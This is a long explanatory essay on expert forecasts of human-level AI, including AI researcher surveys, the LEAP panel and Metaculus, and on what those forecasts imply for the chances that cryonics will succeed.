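# Will human-level AI arrive within about eighty years? Expert forecasts and what they mean for cryonics

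## The claim and the terms it depends on

Cryonics is the practice of cooling a person's body or brain to a very low temperature soon after legal death and keeping it there, in the hope that future medicine can restore the person to life. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way. Some people still expect it to work because they think researchers will probably build human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI able to do nearly every intellectual task a human can, by about 2106. They think such AI could then do the medical research that revival requires, giving a person preserved now a fair chance of benefiting from it.

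The window from 2026 to 2106 is about one lifetime. It is also longer than the history of AI research, which historians usually date from a workshop in 1956.

Several predictions sit inside the claim, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Preservation keeps the brain's information, that is, the structures that hold the person's memories and personality.
2. Storage lasts for as long as the patient needs it.
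3. Human-level AI arrives.
4. Human-level AI leads to a technology for revival.
5. Someone uses that technology on the patient.

Let p₁ be the chance that the brain's information survives preservation, p₂ the chance that storage then lasts, and so on down the list, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The chance of revival by this route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If each step has an 80% chance, the product is about 33%, and it can never exceed its smallest factor. Evidence about the arrival of AI bears on p₃ and to some degree on p₄, but it doesn't improve the chance of revival for someone whose brain decayed before anyone reached it.

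Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in cryonics, count this multiplication of uncertain steps among the common objections. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and advocate of cryonics, warns in *Will Cryonics Work?* that multiplying can also give too low a probability. His example is a sceptic who requires that civilization survive, that the cryonics organization survive, and that someone have the resources to revive the patient. If each condition is given an invented probability of 50%, the sceptic's result is 12.5%. But if the organization survives, civilization has survived too, and the resources are probably available. Because the three conditions would nearly always be met or fail together, the true figure would be not far below 50%.

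Merkle's version of the argument doesn't involve AI. He requires only that the brain's information survive until revival technology exists. He expects that technology to come from molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds and repairs things atom by atom) and allows centuries for it. Human-level AI matters because it might shorten the wait. If it came late, cryonics could still succeed, but the eighty-year timetable would no longer apply.

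### What happens to a preserved person

In *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for the field, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) report that in every jurisdiction they know of, a cryonics team must wait until a health professional has pronounced legal death. In the best case, the team is already at the bedside. It restores some circulation with chest compressions or a pump, gives drugs against blood clots and brain swelling, and moves the body to a facility, where technicians pump cryoprotectants through the blood vessels. At high concentration, these chemicals let tissue cool into a glass-like solid without forming ice, a process called vitrification. The body, or sometimes only the head or brain, then goes into liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, where most chemical reactions nearly stop. An alternative is to treat the brain first with a fixative such as glutaraldehyde, which locks its proteins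 in place. Fixation preserves the fine structure very well but alters the tissue chemically, and a future reviver would have to undo the alteration.

Cryonics is a small practice, with 2,859 members at three organizations in September 2024 (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*). It is also well outside mainstream science. In 2018, the Society for Cryobiology, a scientific body for research on living things at low temperatures, described it as speculation or hope and not science.

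Radomski and Vita-More explain why nobody can reverse the procedure today. Cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations needed for vitrification. Large bodies cool and warm unevenly, so tissue cracks, or ice forms during rewarming. Most patients also go without oxygen for a time between the last heartbeat and the arrival of the cryoprotectant. A reviver would also have to cure whatever the patient died of.

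Researchers have got further with organs and tissue. They have vitrified a rat kidney, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rat, which it then kept alive. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, and kept them in the glassy state for up to seven days. After rewarming, the cells took up oxygen at about three quarters of the normal rate and responded to electrical stimulation. The slices still showed long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. This is encouraging evidence that vitrification can preserve the mechanisms memory depends on. But the slices were about a third of a millimetre thick and cooled at an estimated 130 °C per second, and nobody can cool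 a whole human brain nearly that fast.

Advocates of cryonics, who do not claim that present methods are reversible, appeal to a different standard of death, which Merkle published in 1992 and restates in *Information-Theoretic Death*. On this standard, a person is dead once the brain structures behind memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. This differs from legal death, since a court may declare a sailor dead who is alive on a desert island, and from clinical death, since doctors may honor a patient's request not to restart the heart even when they could. Merkle compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the data remain on the disk, and with enough effort someone could rebuild the machine around them. Burning the disk and stirring the ashes would destroy the data, as cremation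 destroys the structures behind a person's memory and personality.

No technology could restore someone who has suffered information-theoretic death, however capable AI becomes. Better AI might help a reviver interpret badly damaged tissue, but only if the tissue still holds enough information.

Nobody knows where the line falls. The review *Structural brain preservation* presents as a hypothesis the idea that the brain's physical and molecular arrangement encodes personality and long-term memory, and acknowledges that nobody has proven that present methods preserve a person. McKenzie and colleagues add that strokes, dementia and long delays after the heart stops can each destroy structure before preservation begins, and that a person's identity may be lost by degrees. Few people outside cryonics defend the standard, according to the ethics paper *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of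 double effect*, although it overlaps with theories of personal identity that philosophers have debated for centuries.

### What counts as human-level AI

People who forecast human-level AI are often forecasting different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series of surveys of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts, which asked about two such events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, respondents were to judge what is feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt it, and to exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself,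 such as sitting on a jury. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, Grace and colleagues reason that HLMI should mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists several. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues use it for a system with the mental range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten abilities such as reasoning and memory. HLMI also has more than one meaning. In an older survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that can handle most professions about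 as well as an ordinary person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than people can.

An example from surgery illustrates the differences. A hypothetical system has no hands, but it reads scans, chooses the operation, plans each cut and explains the risks to the patient better than a good surgeon does. It is just as capable at every other kind of desk work.

- Hendrycks and his colleagues could call it AGI, since they measure mental abilities.
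- Under OpenAI's definition it might pass as well, depending on how much of the economy's valuable work needs a body.
- It is not HLMI, because stitching a wound is a task and the system cannot do it.
- FAOL has not arrived either, because hospitals still need surgeons.

If the system had robotic hands that operated superbly but cost five times as much as a surgeon, it would still fall short of HLMI and FAOL because of its price. If it cost less than a surgeon, surgery would no longer prevent either milestone from being reached, even if every hospital refused to buy the machine.

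That last case matters because a patient in storage gains nothing from a machine that nobody uses. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably changes society. Electric power raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a forecast of HLMI only covers when it will first exist, and the last two steps of the cryonics argument depend on what people do afterwards.

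HLMI is also a stricter standard than human-level AI in the general sense, because it requires machines to do manual work and to do all work more cheaply than people. Anyone who expects HLMI by 2106 should therefore expect human-level AI by then too. Whether the same follows from an AGI forecast depends on the definition the forecaster had in mind.

### How to read a forecast

The public usually sees AI forecasts as a single median date, the year by which the forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of having arrived. The eighty-year claim depends instead on the cumulative probability at 2106, which is the chance that human-level AI has arrived by then.

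A hypothetical forecaster puts 50% on human-level AI arriving by 2060, 25% on it arriving between then and 2106, and 25% on a later date or never. Her median date is 2060, and her answer to the eighty-year question is 75%. Someone who hears only the median could miss the 25% chance she gives to human-level AI not arriving within the eighty years, because 2060 is 46 years before that period ends.

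Another forecaster with the same median might leave only 5% for the time after 2106, and would answer 95%. A third might have a median date of 2115, outside the window, and still give 48% by 2106. A median date determines only whether a forecaster's probability for 2106 is above or below 50%.

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half for the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For a survey held in 2023, the 50-year answers reach only to 2073, so for the second half of respondents any figure for 2106 comes from the curve rather than from their answers. A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't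 represent the view that human-level AI may never arrive.

Some forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when answering the HLMI questions, but not the FAOL questions. The HLMI answers therefore leave out the chance that a great war or other catastrophe stops research. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2106 if science continues undisturbed, a 10% chance of serious disruption, and a 20% chance that AI would still arrive by then despite the disruption. The unconditional probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%.

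It is not obvious which of the two figures to use for cryonics. A war that stopped AI research might also stop deliveries of liquid nitrogen, in which case storage would fail and the date of AI would no longer matter to the patient. Since p₃ is the chance of human-level AI given that storage has lasted, a reader who has already allowed for such a war in p₂ should lean towards the conditional figure to avoid counting the war twice. But the storage tanks could stay cold through a long ban on AI development, so the allowance for a ban belongs in p₃.

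## Surveys of AI researchers

Several teams have asked AI researchers when they expect human-level AI. These researchers know the technology well, but few are trained in forecasting, and changes in a question's wording can move their answers by decades. Most of the median dates fall well before 2106. The exception is full automation of labor, which researchers placed in the next century until the latest round of the AI Impacts surveys.

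### Results since 2012

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early and much-quoted survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on general AI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. About 31% replied. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answer for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and for a 90% chance it was 2075.

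The typical respondent therefore gave at least a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2106. This directly supports the eighty-year claim, but only 170 people responded, and the organizers had found many of them at meetings for enthusiasts of general AI. The survey's definition of human-level AI was also less demanding than those in later surveys.

AI Impacts has recruited more systematically, writing to researchers who published in leading AI venues during the previous year, either all those it can reach or a random sample. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and later rounds added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 20,066 authors and offered each $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

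The team ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organizers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

The table gives the years by which respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people) and of FAOL (machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people).

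| Round | Replies | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues explain that they later made small changes to their code and data cleaning, which moved the date to 2060.

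All four HLMI dates are inside the eighty-year window. The FAOL date was outside it in the first three rounds and is inside it by eight years in the fourth. It could move out again, since it moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it started to move earlier.

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, so it would be unsurprising if researchers had changed their minds. The shift could also have come from sampling, because the 2023 survey drew on more venues. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found that their HLMI date was within a year of the others'. They also compared the 2022 and 2023 answers from people who had answered in the same format. Among these, the HLMI date moved about 12 years earlier, with a 95%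 confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. The FAOL date moved about 38 years earlier, with a wider interval of 13 to 62 years.

Forecasts of nearer and more specific events moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the expected date for these tasks came forward by one year on average. For 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, the newer forecasts were later than the original ones, although the HLMI date was earlier. It is hard to see a good reason to expect most of these tasks later but the whole set of human tasks sooner. Researchers' forecasts of HLMI seem to depend partly on a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

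### How three answers become a forecast for 2106

A published date such as 2047 depends on how the team fits a curve to each person's three answers and how it combines the curves. Tom Adamczewski separates these two steps in his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and notes that each requires judgement. These choices matter more for the eighty-year question than for the median date.

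The gamma distribution that the AI Impacts team uses has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. With some shapes, the chance of arrival stays low for years and then climbs steeply. In the simplest case, the chance per year stays constant as long as the event has not happened, and the cumulative probability is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where t is the number of years since the survey and m is the person's median wait. Someone with a median wait of 30 years gives 50% after 30 years, 75% after 60 and 87.5% after 90.

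Since a gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each person supplies three points, the curve usually can't pass through all of them. The software picks the closest fit. To combine n people, the team averages their probabilities for each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers have median waits of 10, 30 and 200 years, each with a curve of the simple kind. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after about 31 years, and the middle researcher's forecast reaches it after 30, so the choice between them hardly affects the median date. After 80 years, however, the three researchers give nearly 100%, 84% and 24%. The researcher with the 200-year median brings the average down to 69%, which is 15 percentage points below the middle forecast.

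The choice of curve matters too. For HLMI, the longest period the survey asked about was 40 years instead of the usual 50, because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. For half of the 2023 sample, the answers about HLMI therefore stop at 2063.

A hypothetical researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI. She gives a 20% chance that it will exist within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 55% within 40, and she would have said 73% if asked about 2106. The gamma curve that best fits her three answers can't level off below 100%, and it gives almost 80% for that year. The other half of the sample could express such doubts more directly, by writing "never" when the survey asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. The team recorded those answers as 100 million years and reports that the exact number made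 no difference to the results.

Grace and colleagues plot the combined curves for the 2023 round but do not state a probability for 2106. The dates they report for FAOL, a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, allow a rough estimate. The simple curve with a median wait of 93 years passes almost exactly through both points and gives 46% for 2106. This should be close to the true figure, because 2106 is only ten years before the 50% date. For the December 2024 round, the probability of FAOL by 2106 must be a little over 50%, and a curve of the same kind gives about 54%.

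The estimate for HLMI is much less certain. The published results of the 2023 survey give a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The simple curve that best fits these points gives 91% by 2106, but that is almost sixty years after the last published date. The true average is probably lower, because respondents who gave very late dates reduce it, as the third researcher did in the example above. We can be certain only that the figure is above 50%.

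The same population of researchers, in the same month, put the chance of human-level AI by 2106 at about 46% when asked about occupations and at perhaps 80% or more when asked about tasks. How much the surveys support the eighty-year claim depends largely on which answer is more trustworthy.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

In every round, respondents have put FAOL at least 56 years after HLMI, although HLMI should mean that FAOL is already here or close. The organizers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to more cautious people answering the questions about occupations.

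The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap the weirdest part of the survey. He asks whether researchers really expect people to build AI that outperforms them at everything and then leave it mostly idle for generations, even while it carries out AI research. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* thinks FAOL should follow HLMI after only a short lag, perhaps caused by expensive robots or legal restrictions. Even that lag is hard to justify on the survey's definitions, because HLMI already requires machines to be cheaper than people, and respondents were told in both questions to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

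Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer several guesses.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the FAOL answers, unlike the HLMI answers, could allow for wars and other disasters. This probably explains some of the gap, but explaining all of it would require an extreme view of the future. If researchers gave a 90% chance by 2116 in an undisturbed world, lowering that to 50% would require a 44% chance of a disaster that stopped AI for the rest of that period. Respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 but of FAOL only by 2037, and few can have expected a catastrophe that soon.

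The survey has some evidence against the possible explanation that respondents thought of physical work when they considered occupations and of mental work when they considered tasks. Before they dated FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into categories, and the most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named electricians and plumbers more often.

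Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption and estimated when machines would actually replace the last human workers. The published results don't show whether they did. If they did, the FAOL dates are partly forecasts of when people will adopt the technology.

The order of the questions may have had the largest effect. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named their hard-to-automate job and put a date on that. They had therefore spent several minutes thinking about particular obstacles before they reached FAOL, while the HLMI group had not. Other answers in the survey also suggest that researchers give later dates when they consider one difficult job than when they consider all human work at once. In 2023, respondents dated the full automation of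 surgery and of AI research later than HLMI, although machines that do every task better than people must already be better surgeons and AI researchers. They also expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but only 24 for HLMI.

It is unclear whether the HLMI or the FAOL date is better. Thinking about particular jobs may correct a careless first guess, or it may make people focus on the hardest case and become too pessimistic. For cryonics, the FAOL figure can serve as a cautious estimate, because human-level AI in the general sense is easier to reach and should come no later than FAOL. A reader who distrusts the HLMI answers can still use the FAOL figure from the latest round, which puts the probability slightly above one half by 2106.

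### Asking for a date or for a probability

The survey's two answer formats also affected the forecasts, though by less. In 2023, people who named years for set probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. For people who gave probabilities for set periods, it was 34 years away, in 2057. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally to get the published date of 2047.

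The median wait for HLMI doubles with the format of the question, so it is a poor guide to the decade in which HLMI will arrive. The format matters less for the eighty-year claim. On the simple curve used above, a median wait of 17 years gives about a 97% chance of HLMI by 2106, and a median wait of 34 years gives about 82%. Both figures are probably too high, for the reason already given, but the difference between them is much smaller than the difference between HLMI and FAOL.

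The team also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human ability the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. Most respondents thought that progress had sped up during their careers, so this date may be too late. But nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, and some of the hardest abilities may not belong to any existing area of research. The projection is closer to the HLMI answers than to the FAOL answers, but it is too crude to show which are more accurate.

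Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size count against the accuracy of their forecasts, but they point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions. It can't remove a shared error, and a misleading question pushes most of its readers the same way.

### Who answered and who did not

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. In a discussion of the results titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter argues that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. If researchers who find human-level AI far-fetched also ignored the invitation, the published median date is too early.

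Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large mailing, and cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not tell that the survey would ask about disasters. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but she doubts that the share is so high.

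The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond than others. Citation count and years in the field had no significant effect on the predicted HLMI date, but respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Correcting for this would move the overall date slightly earlier, the opposite of what the critics suspect.

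These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't exclude one. Researchers of the same age, region and citation count may hold opposite views about AI, and the sceptics among them may be less likely to respond. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the forecasts come from people who had not studied the question closely. The response rate fell to 10% in December 2024, so the reassuring comparison from 2023 may not hold for the latest forecasts.

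Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. Someone who thinks AI is a dead end is unlikely to spend years publishing papers on it, so a survey would probably miss that person even if everyone invited responded.

The survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the organizers raise this problem because those companies publish less and less in the venues the survey recruits from. Staff at these companies can see unreleased systems, so they may know things that other researchers don't, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress.

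There is some evidence that academic and company researchers think differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading companies in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI which automates AI research would lead to explosive growth. This finding concerns what happens once AI can do research, and 25 interviews can't show how far the forecast HLMI date would move if more company researchers took part in the surveys. Any shift would probably be towards an earlier date.

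The answers are also old, and the same researchers might answer differently now. The latest round closed 21 months before its results appeared, and the HLMI date had already shifted by 13 years in less time than that. Grace asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates, which seems right for the median dates. The finding that most researchers expect HLMI within eighty years is more reliable, because the HLMI date would have to slip by more than sixty years to overturn it.

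### A small poll from October 2026

The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey, polling 103 researchers online in October 2026. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. This is close to human-level AI in the general sense, and so easier to reach than HLMI.

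On that definition, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Four people (3.9%) thought it could not be built.

With 103 respondents, the 22.3% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if Cybernews had sampled at random. Playtech reports no response rate, and researchers with strong opinions may have been the most willing to answer. The poll also cannot show that expectations have changed since December 2024, because Cybernews asked about a different milestone and recruited respondents differently.

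Respondents to the Cybernews survey were less confident about methods than about dates. When asked what AGI would take, 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% believed that AGI was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have believed this and also that AGI needs a breakthrough. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but discoveries can't be scheduled, so a forecast that depends on one should have a wider range of dates than "within five years".

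## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

A survey of AI researchers usually collects each person's opinion once, and nobody checks later whether that person forecasts well. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms try to improve on this. Some choose people for their expertise or their record of accurate forecasts, and others let anyone join and score their forecasts. They repeat some questions months later, often ask for written reasons, and mix questions about distant decades with ones that will be answered soon. Readers can then check a group's accuracy on the near-term questions before deciding how far to trust its forecasts for 2106.

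The panel that has studied AI most closely gives a demanding form of AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Forecasts on Metaculus, a large public platform, imply a higher probability for a different milestone. Recent panels have made large errors about AI, mostly by underestimating how fast it would progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the panel's monthly surveys. The panel began with more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists and technologists), 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public.

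Twenty of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP therefore includes some of the company staff whom the AI Impacts surveys tend to miss. In the first three waves, experts' forecasts differed little by where they worked. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on many questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

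The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system would count as AGI if it met two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
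- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition leaves out manual work and allows a higher price than HLMI does, so the surgical system without hands from the earlier example could qualify. But its standard for office work is high, and a system that matched the average lawyer, accountant and programmer would not meet it, even though that system would be close to human-level AI in the general sense. Anyone who expects LEAP's AGI by a certain year should therefore expect human-level AI by then too.

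The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, in the judgement of most LEAP panelists. The institute also asked when this would happen if it happened before 2100. The median expert's answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the overall chance for each year, multiply by the 80%:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

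The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median is about 2057, because the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by that year is about 40%.

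The probability for the eighty-year window is roughly the experts' 80% by 2100, plus a little for the years to 2106. The experts' probability rises by only 20 percentage points between 2065 and 2100, so six more years would probably add no more than three or four. The total is close to the rough estimate for HLMI from the researcher surveys and well above the estimate for full automation of labor. Unlike the HLMI question, LEAP's published question has no clause that sets aside wars and other disruptions, so the remaining 20% should include futures in which a catastrophe or a ban stops the research.

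Multiplying one panel median by another gives only an approximate answer. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 30%, 90% and 50% respectively. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are about 29%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 29%. The error disappears if the panelists who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, as seems likely. The published medians don't show how closely the real panel fits that pattern.

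A median also does not show how far panelists disagree. In an earlier wave, LEAP's organizers asked for the chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The top quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less.

### Predicting the panel's own verdict

For the AGI question, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The organizers need a rule like this because nobody can test a system in every office job, and experts may disagree about the result. In the Cybernews poll, some researchers thought AGI already existed and others thought nobody could build it.

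An earlier LEAP question, which drew strong criticism, also relied on the panel's later judgment. In the first wave, the organizers described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match to reality. The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported these predicted shares as the chances of the two scenarios.

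Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability. One panelist may be certain that 28% of her colleagues will choose the slow scenario. Another may think there is a 28% chance that all of them will choose it and a 72% chance that none will. Both can reasonably answer 28%, but the first is sure that the slow scenario will lose the vote, while the second gives it a 28% chance of winning. The institute agreed and corrected its report, which now gives the average expert's prediction of the share of panelists who will choose each scenario.

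Another objection was that the slow scenario wasn't slow. By 2030, AI in that scenario could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected much less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and agreed that the institute should say so when it presented the results. That reply is reasonable, but calling so much progress "slow" may have led panelists to treat it as the least they should expect.

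The AGI question is about the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids confusing votes with probabilities. But panelists still have to predict a future panel's opinion. LEAP plans to run until 2028, and most of today's panelists will have died by 2100, so the majority in the question is partly hypothetical. Panelists who expect experts to keep arguing for years after the criteria are met should give a later date for agreement than for AGI itself, though such a delay matters little over eighty years.

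### Metaculus

Anyone can join Metaculus and submit probabilities. The platform combines them into a community forecast and awards points for accuracy once the answer is known. Two of its questions have attracted nearly two thousand forecasters each.

The easier milestone is a "weakly general" AI system. A user called Anthony opened the question in January 2020, as the page for Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, records. The full criteria appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single, unified system must

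- pass a Turing test, in which it passes for a human in conversation, of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd questions, which require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

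A typical college-educated person could do all of this, so it is a much lower standard than human-level AI. The date also depends on whether anyone shows that one system can do everything on the list, or whether a developer credibly claims that it can.

The other question, about the "first general AI system", has harder criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and audio files. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming. The car task adds some physical skill, but a system could pass every test and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

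The table shows how the community's median dates moved. The last column gives the period containing the middle half of the forecast for the general system.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Middle half, general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
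| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast date for the general system moved about three years later during 2025, then more than two years earlier between June and October 2026. It is now only seven months later than it was in February 2025, although twenty months have passed.

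The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the community's median date for the weakly general question was then January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its forecast from early 2020. January 2026 passed without a system that settled the question. A median date should pass without the event about half the time, so this one case doesn't show that the community was badly wrong, but it does show that Metaculus can be too early about AI as well as too late.

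As of 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by a date a month earlier. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because under the original rules the arrival date is the day somebody first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges only recognize it later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

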